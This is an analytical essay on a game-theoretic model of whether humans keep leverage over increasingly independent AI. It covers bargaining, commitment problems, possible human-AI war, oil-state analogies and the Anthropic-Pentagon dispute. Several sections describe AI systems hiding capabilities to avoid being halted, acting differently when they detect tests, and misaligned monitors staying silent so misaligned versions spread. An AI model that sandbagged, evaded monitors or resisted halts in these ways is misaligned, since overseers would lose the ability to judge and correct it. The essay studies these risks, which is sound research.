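Mohseni's model can represent this as a cost that a breakdown imposes on the AI, so it is consistent with the mathematics. But exchange could then keep people above the baseline for somewhat longer than the main results suggest. The cost would not help people at θ = 1, where they could reach the baseline only if they could hold more than a quarter of the resources without any deal.

### Several AI systems bidding for people

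The model mostly treats AI as one party. In practice, several companies or AI systems might compete for people's help, and Mohseni accepts that this would raise the human share. If people can work with only one AI, the rivals raise their offers until the winner gains nothing by winning. People then receive the full value of their help, 1 − θ.

In the example with θ = 0.5, competition would raise people's share of the resources from 10 to 50 per cent and their payoff from 0.330 to 0.865. This would solve the problem of a single strong bargainer. At θ = 0.8, the same competition would give people 20 per cent of the resources and a payoff of 0.551, below the baseline. If AI needed nothing from people, rival systems would have nothing to bid for.

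Competition may also be weaker than the number of AI systems suggests. Copies of one model, or different models run by one company, could bargain as a single party. The calculation also assumes that people choose a partner jointly. If they competed with each other for work instead, they could bid the price down again.

### Could growth make people cheap to support?

AI might make the economy so large that people could live well on a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky points out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had captured the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford $77 doesn't in itself give Arnault a reason to pay it, and being able to spare Earth wouldn't in itself give the AI a reason to do so.

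The model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose AI made human resources 100 times more productive than in the example, so that s rose from 4 to 400. People would then need only 0.25 per cent of all resources to match their old standard of living. An AI that needed nothing from them and did not care about them would still do better by keeping that 0.25 per cent for itself.

But growth matters a lot if the AI cares even a little. If s and capability both rose a hundredfold, the minimum alignment would stay at 0.28 instead of rising to 0.98. Growth would also let exchange work for longer because people would need a smaller share, but only if a small share were also enough to keep them productive.

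Whether this happens depends on how fast people's needs shrink compared with the AI's uses for resources. Mohseni doubts that those needs can keep shrinking fast enough indefinitely, since people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. The objection therefore weakens the claim that alignment must be nearly perfect, but it does not show that people could do without alignment.

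### Would an AI that needs nothing leave people alone?

Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people lose influence, AI systems can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers today rarely get in the way of anyone's goals, so almost nobody has a reason to fight them. More people would have a reason if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments.

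People often harm wild animals without meaning to, for instance by clearing forests. Barnett gives three reasons why AI systems might treat people better than that. People can negotiate and keep agreements. They might also use technology to become more capable themselves. Today's AI systems might also support norms that protect weaker parties, because they could one day be weaker than newer systems.

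Mohseni agrees that people would keep their baseline if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything they had (δ = 0 in the model). The mutualism would be over, because neither side would gain from the other, but people would be no worse off than before AI. With δ at 0.5, they would keep half the baseline, even if the AI had no wish to harm them and merely outbid them for land, energy and materials.

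Whether the AI wants what people have matters more than whether they are in its way. *Can the AI be satisfied* compares people to chimpanzees, which are endangered although many humans care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. Humans want land and wood, and they can use the land chimpanzees live on as well as the land they already have. Likewise, a very capable AI could use resources both on Earth and elsewhere in the solar system.

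People might also remain a threat to an AI because they could build a rival. That would give the AI a reason to interfere with them even if it had little use for their resources. Barnett replies that economies with AI would produce so much more that even people in a weak position could probably retire comfortably. That is plausible if they keep what they own. In this model, once the AI no longer needs them, that depends on whether they have leverage over the AI or the AI cares about them.

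### Will there always be new work for people?

Technology has often created work as well as replaced it. According to Brynjolfsson, about 60 per cent of workers were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Smith gives dance therapists and digital marketers as examples of new jobs. In 2018, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model in which new tasks for people can keep appearing while machines take over old ones. Mohseni cites this model and accepts that AI's dependence on people need not end if new tasks keep appearing.

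New tasks protect people only if AI cannot soon do them too. Earlier machines could do a narrow range of things, so people had time to move into new work. They would not have that time if an AI could learn a new occupation as quickly as a person. The number of new occupations since 1940 is little help in judging whether AI will be able to do this. The new work would also have to be valuable enough that, in the example, losing all human work would reduce the AI's output by more than a quarter, however many occupations that work was spread across.

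People may also prefer to get certain things from other people. Mohseni cites the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. This could keep teachers, nurses and musicians in work even if machines could do their jobs. But the demand would come from other people, who would still need resources of their own to pay for the work. An AI with its own goals might have no use for such work, and it would be just as independent of people as before.

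## Why do balanced arrangements break down over time?

People and AI systems could start out equally dependent on each other and later lose that balance, and not only because AI comes to need people less. A party whose power is growing may be unable to guarantee that it will keep to the same terms later, or may hide how strong it has become. Less generous versions of AI may multiply faster than generous ones. Each firm or state may save money by automating, whatever the others do. These causes rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one does not rule out the others.

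### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

Political scientists developed the idea of the commitment problem to explain wars. Suppose two states dispute a territory, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can expect 40 per cent of the value from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Rational leaders may still fail to reach one for essentially two reasons. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and gain by misrepresenting it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement, which is the commitment problem.

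In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several kinds of untrustworthy settlement to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A state about to become much stronger can promise to respect today's border, but its neighbour knows that it will gain by reopening the question once it is stronger. Better information doesn't necessarily help. In Powell's account, Britain grew more certain in 1939 that it would rather fight Hitler than accommodate him, because he wanted more than Britain was willing to concede.

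The two-period version of Mohseni's bargaining model applies this to AI. After the first period, people can halt the transition to more capable and more independent AI, which keeps the existing deal in force. If they let the transition go ahead, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position. People halt the transition whenever they expect the new deal to give them less than they already have.

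### A halt that leaves both sides worse off

In a hypothetical case, people and an AI population together produce 100 units a year, of which people get 60 and the AI gets 40. The transition would raise output to 300. If people then received 100 and the AI 200, both would be much better off.

But after the transition, the AI could produce 250 without people, while people would have only 20 without the AI. Cooperation would add 30 to their combined total. If they split that gain evenly, people would get 35 and the AI 265. People can see that they would drop from 60 to 35, so they halt the transition. Compared with the 100/200 split, halting leaves people with 40 less a year and the AI with 160 less.

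The AI could promise people 100, but it would gain another 65 a year by breaking that promise after the transition, when people could no longer enforce it. If the AI could bind itself beforehand, the halt would be unnecessary. Mohseni proves more generally that when the AI can commit to a later share, people halt only if no later deal would have been better for both sides.

Paying people in advance would not work here either, because they would lose 250 over ten years and the AI earns only 40 in the year before the transition. But the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same decline came in ten yearly steps of 2.5, and people could stop before each step, they would lose at most 25 from one step over the following ten years. The AI could pay that out of a single year's income.

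An AI that cared enough about people would not need to bind itself, but a moderate amount of care can make things worse. Mohseni computed an example for a grid of possible later situations. People halted wastefully in 65 per cent of them when the AI's alignment was 0, in 86 per cent when it was 0.8, in 43 per cent at 0.99, and in none at 0.998 or above. The rise at 0.8 looks odd at first. It happens because a moderately aligned AI already gives people an excellent deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. (As with the earlier alignment figures, the exact values depend on the units.)

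All this assumes that people can act together, that they can stop the transition, and that stopping preserves what they have. A halt in one country that others ignored might meet none of these conditions, and people would then face the worse terms without having had the choice.

### From a failed bargain to a war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the same problem could lead to violence. A declining power may attack before its rival grows stronger, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power because more data and computing improve them predictably, because some abilities appear suddenly, and because AI increasingly helps build better AI. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since gradual shifts leave more room for the step-by-step bargain described above.

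Some of the things people and AI systems might bargain over would change who is stronger. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, as do people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because letting an AI improve a little also lets it become a little more powerful. States have the same difficulty with high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next dispute.

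A war between people and AI might also be harder to limit than one between states. Enemies often respect limits that both recognise, such as a border, a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and each side protects something of its own by doing so. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own to protect in this way. Their data centres may be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people.

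Goldstein confines the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, conflicting goals and the ability to plan strategically. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little to lose by fighting. The argument therefore covers the period when the two sides are near a balance, so it is relevant here but supports only limited conclusions about the longer term.

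Even in that period, a shift in power does not make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in fighting depends partly on chance. Advanced AI systems might also be better than states at making credible promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that they could let a counterpart inspect copies of them. That might work well between AI systems that can understand each other's inner workings. People can't yet interpret AI systems reliably, and Goldstein counts this difficulty among the causes of war.

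### Why a capable AI might appear weak

People's power to halt AI protects them only if they know when to use it, but it also gives AI systems a reason to hide what they can do. Mohseni shows this with a model in which people see how an AI performs on a test and then decide whether to halt it. They would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, because they cannot tell whether it is aligned and the risk is too great on average. A capable AI gains by hiding if

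cost of hiding < (1 − chance of detection) × value of continuing

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, hiding subtracts 2 whether or not it succeeds, and evaluators catch 30 per cent of attempts. Hiding then brings the AI 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 on average, while performing honestly brings it nothing because people halt it. The AI therefore has an incentive to hide unless evaluators catch at least 80 per cent of attempts.

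An aligned AI has the same incentive, and possibly a stronger one, because it expects people to benefit if it continues. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 30 are highly capable, and half of those are aligned. Running a less capable system benefits people by 1, an aligned capable one benefits them by 5, and a misaligned capable one harms them by 10. With honest tests, people would halt all 30 capable systems, run the other 70 and gain 70.

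If all the capable systems hide, evaluators catch 9 of them and 21 pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a system is highly capable from 30 per cent to only about 23 per cent. People still do better by running the 91 systems that passed than by halting everything, but their gain falls from 70 to 17.5. Catching a system hiding is no evidence that it is misaligned, because aligned and misaligned systems hide equally often.

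Highly capable systems must also not be too common, making up at most about 36 per cent of the total in this example. Above that share, if every capable system hid, people would lose on average by trusting a pass. But if people stopped trusting passes, capable systems would lose more than they gained by hiding, so they would stop, and a pass would become trustworthy again. The model then has no stable outcome in which each side always makes the same choice.

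The result about aligned systems depends on a narrow idea of alignment. An AI that cared about people's welfare but was also strongly averse to deceiving them would perform honestly and accept the halt. In the example, this aversion, counted as a cost of hiding, would have to exceed 7, or somewhat more if the AI also valued the good it expected to do. People could also change the rule for halting. Mohseni advises against basing the decision on capability alone, since every capable AI then has a reason to conceal its capability. If aligned systems could continue however capable they were, they would have less reason to hide their capability, but people would need a reliable way to recognise which systems are aligned.

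### Do AI systems behave differently in tests?

To hide, an AI would at least have to recognise a test, and current models increasingly do. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in nearly every run of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

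Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in comparable real use, with gaps of 10 to 37 percentage points. The models succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they identified the test's purpose, but in 23 per cent when they misidentified it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions. OpenAI could match tests to real cases only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

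A small experiment found the change that safety researchers fear more, a model behaving better when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

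Developers could know more about how large such effects are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

None of these studies found a model concealing a capability because it expected people to halt it. They measured conduct, such as obeying warnings or avoiding shortcuts, rather than how much a model could do. Mohseni cites separate research in which experimenters got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. So models can hide their capabilities, and they can often tell when someone is testing them. We don't know whether they would combine the two on their own to avoid a halt. Researchers are also studying the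 other part of Mohseni's condition, the chance of detection. In December 2025, the UK's AISI published an exercise that compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

### Versions that keep more for themselves

Even if every AI system were open about its abilities, the mix of systems could change, because developers copy, modify and retire models all the time. Mohseni assumes that each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. In practice, a version that earns more or spends less on people might get more computing power and more copies.

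An aligned version leaves people a share x_a of its resources and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned version leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned versions spread if σq is smaller than x_a, meaning they lose less to penalties on average than aligned versions leave to people.

The penalty can weaken as misaligned versions spread. If people use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, some of the monitors will themselves be misaligned and won't report anything. Mohseni represents this by writing the chance of detection as q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share of the population and q₀ is the chance of detection when almost every monitor is aligned. The two kinds of version then grow equally fast when the misaligned share is

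1 − x_a / (σq₀)

This is a tipping point. Misaligned versions die out if their share is below it and take over if their share is above it. Suppose aligned versions leave people a quarter of their resources (x_a = 0.25), a detected version loses half of what it has (σ = 0.5), and q₀ is 0.8. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.25/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.375.

| Misaligned share | Chance of detection | Misaligned versions keep | Aligned versions keep | Misaligned share then |
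|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | Falls |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Falls |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Stays the same |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.75 | Rises |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.75 | Rises |

Just above the tipping point, misaligned versions have only a slight advantage, so people might notice little at first. The advantage grows as more of the monitors go bad.

If q₀ falls to 0.5, the tipping point becomes 1 − 0.25/0.25 = 0. The expected penalty then drops below 0.25 as soon as any misaligned versions exist, so even a few can take over, although the monitors still catch nearly half of them at the start. More capable systems may well be harder to detect, which would lower q₀. Monitors from outside the AI population would help, because their chance of detection would not fall as misaligned versions spread. If that chance were 0.8, the expected penalty would stay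 at 0.4 and misaligned versions would always decline.

Selection can also reduce people's share even when every AI system cares about them. If several systems want people to do well, each benefits when another gives people resources. The systems that care most therefore give first and keep less, while the others keep their resources and grow. Mohseni proves that if even one system with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the level that matches their pre-AI baseline or lower. If all systems care equally, the share need not fall.

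This happens sooner when successful versions replace the rest faster. On the illustrative path described earlier, the average human payoff falls below the baseline three-quarters of the way along if the mix of versions stays fixed, about halfway along with moderately fast selection, and before a third of the way along with fast selection. Mohseni chose these speeds, and nobody has measured them for real AI systems.

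Boudry and Friederich (2025), whom Mohseni cites, liken the development of AI to the breeding of domestic animals, because developers choose which models spread. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI systems compete as wild animals do. It is also compatible with Mohseni's model, since a developer who retires a misaligned AI system is sanctioning it. But breeders can select only for traits they notice, and they often select for what buyers like, which is how flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe became popular. Similarly, users tended to give above-average ratings to the harmful conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, so a developer who chose models by ratings alone could unintentionally spread a harmful trait.

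### When each firm pays alone for keeping people

Competition between firms can upset the balance even if AI systems have no goals of their own. Suppose each of ten utilities can save 5 million a year by replacing its control room staff with AI. Each utility that does so leaves the region with fewer trained people to call on in an emergency, which raises the expected cost of outages by 10 million a year. All ten utilities share that cost equally.

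A utility that automates therefore saves 5 million and bears only 1 million of the harm, so it gains 4 million whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves 5 million and loses 10 million, so all would be better off if none had automated. But a utility that kept its staff while the others automated would be even worse off.

The incentive to cut staff depends on how much of the harm falls on others. If each utility bore the whole 10 million, it would keep its staff without any agreement. The owner of a fallback gets part of its benefit, so competition shouldn't remove every human role. The roles most at risk are those that mainly benefit other people, such as training juniors who will later work elsewhere. Customers might also pay extra for a service with human staff, but probably not for a reserve they never see.

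States face similar pressure if they think keeping people in charge of decisions makes them slower than their rivals. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a mathematical model of competing developers, finds that rivals who discover they are close in capability may cut corners on safety to win. Publishing what each side can do is dangerous if a small lead nearly decides the race. If a small lead matters less, publication makes people better off overall, because developers who learn they are far apart compete less. Competition can also bring back the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to develop superintelligence, because the rival could not credibly promise how it would use it later.

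A company can still choose to act alone, but that leaves its rivals free to carry on as before, whereas a law would bind them too. *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi's AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out what AI legislation should include and described steps towards it that the company has already taken on its own.

### Horses, microbes and mitochondria

Working horses are the most commonly cited precedent. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Competition probably played a part, since a farmer who kept horses after they became more expensive than machines would have had higher costs than neighbours who switched.

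But horses could not own land, vote, strike or stop anyone from buying a tractor, and their numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding them. People start with all of these powers and decide for themselves whether to have children. The precedent is good evidence that usefulness can end quickly, but we can't infer much from it about what happens to a group that sees the change coming and can resist it.

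The microbe *Monocercomonoides* is a more extreme case. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, small structures descended from bacteria that once lived independently. *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. It had gained an alternative, like the child in Emerson's example who finds a second playmate.

Such losses are very rare, so the microbe is also some evidence that dependence can last for a very long time if no substitute appears. This offers people limited reassurance, because companies spend heavily to find substitutes for human work, whereas evolution does not search for substitutes on purpose. The analogy also doesn't cover bargaining, because a mitochondrion cannot refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms.

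Other very unequal partnerships have lasted. Most cells still have their mitochondria, although most of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which gives the cell control over the mitochondria. Domestic animals have lived with people for thousands of years. Mohseni argues that such partnerships survive either because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Mitochondria fit both explanations, so they are no evidence that a partner can survive once the stronger side no longer needs it.

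Pets come closer to showing that care can replace need. Many people keep dogs and cats that do no useful work, because they are fond of them, but the owner sets the terms, including whether the animal may breed. Farm animals show that surviving in large numbers does not guarantee a good life. Biologists measure the benefit of a partnership by survival and reproduction. Chickens have benefited greatly from people by that standard, but few people would accept a similar life with AI as an improvement on the world before it.

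Mohseni worries that people would be the domesticated partner. At present the roles are closer to the reverse, because developers decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire. Unlike the ancestors of dogs and chickens, people also know in advance that the roles could change.

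## Which people keep leverage when companies and states control the AI?

Even if developers keep the control they have today and AI systems still do what their owners want, most people could lose their leverage, because the companies and governments that own the systems would need those people less. In Mohseni's model, alignment then measures how much the people in control care about everyone else.

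### What economies, states and cultures have needed people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because an economy, state or culture that badly neglects the people it depends on will eventually stop working. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI could weaken both even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

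In the economy, people's influence comes from their pay. A person can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it for money, and she has money because her work is useful to somebody. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI did most of the work, the income would go to its owners, and businesses would produce what those owners wanted. Other people might still live well on investments or state payments while directing an ever smaller part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

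States have needed people as taxpayers. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue by taxing people's work. Closing schools would save it 5 but would eventually cut people's earnings, and the tax on them, by a quarter, so the government would lose 20 to save 5. If AI companies supplied 90 of the 100 and people only 10, the same closures would still save 5 but lose only 2.5, and a government that looked only at its budget would close the schools.

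Soldiers and police officers can also protect people by refusing orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a mutiny. With AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, a government would need fewer soldiers and police officers and might be able to stop a protest before it grew.

Culture is the least familiar of the three channels. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and spread ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and people chose to share its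 outbursts, so it is weak evidence that culture could continue without people to pass it on.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their profits to influence both the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. That influence could keep a healthy institution from correcting a failing one, for instance by preventing voters from taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Redistribution also creates a new dependence. People who live on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes rely on officials instead of employers, which gives those officials leverage over them.

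Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, even though pensioners do little paid work and no military service. Pensioners vote, and younger voters expect to grow old. Pensions developed in states that depended on workers, and people still staff those states' offices and police forces, but this doesn't show that votes would stop counting if AI did that work. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why institutions would have weaker reasons to serve people. The size of the danger depends on how much of people's present protection comes from being needed, which the paper doesn't measure.

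### The fall in labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP and the share that AI produces. Labour's share fell in the United States in 2026, but people disagree about why. It was already falling in the 2000s, long before chatbots could replace staff, and different economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable firms. The share can also fall without anyone losing work. If pay stays at 50 while profits rise from 50 to 52, labour's share drops from 50 to 49 per cent. Booming sales of AI chips could have this effect before AI has replaced many workers. Falling pay in the occupations that AI does best would be better evidence of lost leverage than the national figure.

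### The intelligence curse and the record of oil states

Rentier states, such as many oil exporters, get much of their income without relying on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI earns their revenue, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, stresses that the worry is wider than unequal wealth. When capital, which includes factories and data centres as well as money, replaces people's labour, they also lose some of their ability to change society.

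In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East and after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and oil can produce growth without moving people into jobs that help them organise. All three explanations have counterparts in an economy run on AI.

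But comparing countries with and without oil may miss other differences between them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian in the long run, and if anything did the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and after that change, oil made a transition to democracy less likely in Haber and Menaldo's own data.

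Resource wealth does not always produce dictatorship. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and an intelligence curse would be most likely where a government relies directly on AI revenue.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which have both had long-ruling autocrats and had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend more on welfare when they face a serious threat of revolt. If so, Omanis benefited because they could threaten their ruler's hold on power, even though he did not need their taxes. AI surveillance would weaken this kind of leverage.

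Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the best off in the world. When companies struck oil in the North Sea in the late 1960s, Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and working courts. Voters can keep control of a windfall, as Norway's did, if their institutions are strong before it arrives. The countries that lead in AI vary in the strength of their institutions, but several are old democracies and start closer to Norway's position than to Equatorial Guinea's.

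Norway doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing people, though, because Norwegians went on working, paying taxes and serving in the army. Every oil state has needed soldiers and officials, and most have expected the oil to run out eventually. A state with sufficiently capable AI and robots might have neither constraint. The evidence from oil states could therefore understate the danger, and we can't determine by how much from any historical case.

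### Why leverage requires a chokepoint

Belonging to a group that others need does not give a person leverage if someone else in the group will do the job for less. Suppose a component is worth 100 to a manufacturer and costs 10 to make. A sole supplier can charge up to 100. If two suppliers can each fill the whole order, they will undercut each other until the price is close to 10. The manufacturer needs the component as badly as before, but its suppliers earn almost nothing above their costs.

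Mohseni proves the same result for groups of people who supply an AI. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. The result roughly holds even when the groups differ. If one supplier's costs are 10 and the other's are 40, the cheaper one can charge just under 40, still far below 100.

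The result assumes that each supplier could meet the whole demand. If the manufacturer needs two components worth 100 each, and each supplier can make only one, both can charge close to 100. This is one reason scarce workers can earn a lot without a union. They lose that advantage when training, or an AI system that guides newcomers, lets more people do the job.

In another calculation, Mohseni divides humanity into an elite of 5 per cent, which controls the computing that AI depends on, and everyone else. Even with no alignment, the elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until AI independence passes 0.92. To stay above its own baseline, the rest of the population needs alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. As before, these values depend on the units. The population average can hide this difference, because a very well-off elite can lift the average above the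 baseline while most people are below it.

The gap comes largely from two assumptions. Mohseni gives the elite more than twice as much bargaining power as everyone else together, and assumes that in a breakdown the elite would lose 20 per cent of their baseline while everyone else would lose 80 per cent. If everyone else had the elite's values for both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The chokepoint result gives a reason to expect people who can replace one another to have less bargaining power, but the calculation illustrates what could follow from such a difference and does not predict its size.

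States can use chokepoints as weapons even when private companies own them. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman point out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012, for example, the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks worldwide, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. AI providers could become hubs that give states both powers, since they handle their customers' data and can refuse them service. The US order that led Anthropic to disable its newest models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can close such a hub, whether or not it wants anything from those who lose access.

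### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government with authority over a hub also has leverage over the company that runs it. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, each tried to use the other's dependence as leverage.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive described the model as "extensively deployed" in critical work such as intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both were only contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's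 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

Officials objected in principle to a vendor limiting how the military used Claude, although a Pentagon spokesman said publicly that the military had no interest in either use, DW reported. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the department had many other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to drop the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude was dangerous to national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which implied that Claude was essential.

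Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even outside military work. These measures gave the government far more leverage than cancelling Anthropic's Pentagon contract would have. The contract was worth at most $200 million, a small sum for a company that investors have since reportedly valued at more than $900 billion. Losing every customer that also worked for the Pentagon would have cost much more. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

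The department also depended on Anthropic, at least for a while. It required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even as it banned contractors from using the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also kept negotiating after the ban, and later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the department was sensitive to losing Claude but expected not to be very vulnerable, because it could move to other vendors. Anthropic did not try to exploit the transition period and repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

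Two courts then reached different conclusions:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Section 4713, which also covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the contract dispute |
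| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |

The courts disagreed only partly because they applied different laws. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the finding that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, because their statute concerned what the company did to its model. But the two courts also interpreted much the same events differently when considering retaliation and the right to a hearing.

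Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that commanders can't be certain critical technology will work when they need it if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A water utility that depends one-sidedly on a vendor has the same worry. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights.

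However, the appeals court's remedy reaches far beyond this dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now designate a software provider simply because the provider can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Almost any leverage a vendor has over the government could then be grounds for excluding that vendor.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling, which still stood at that point, lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it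 out of contractors' work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

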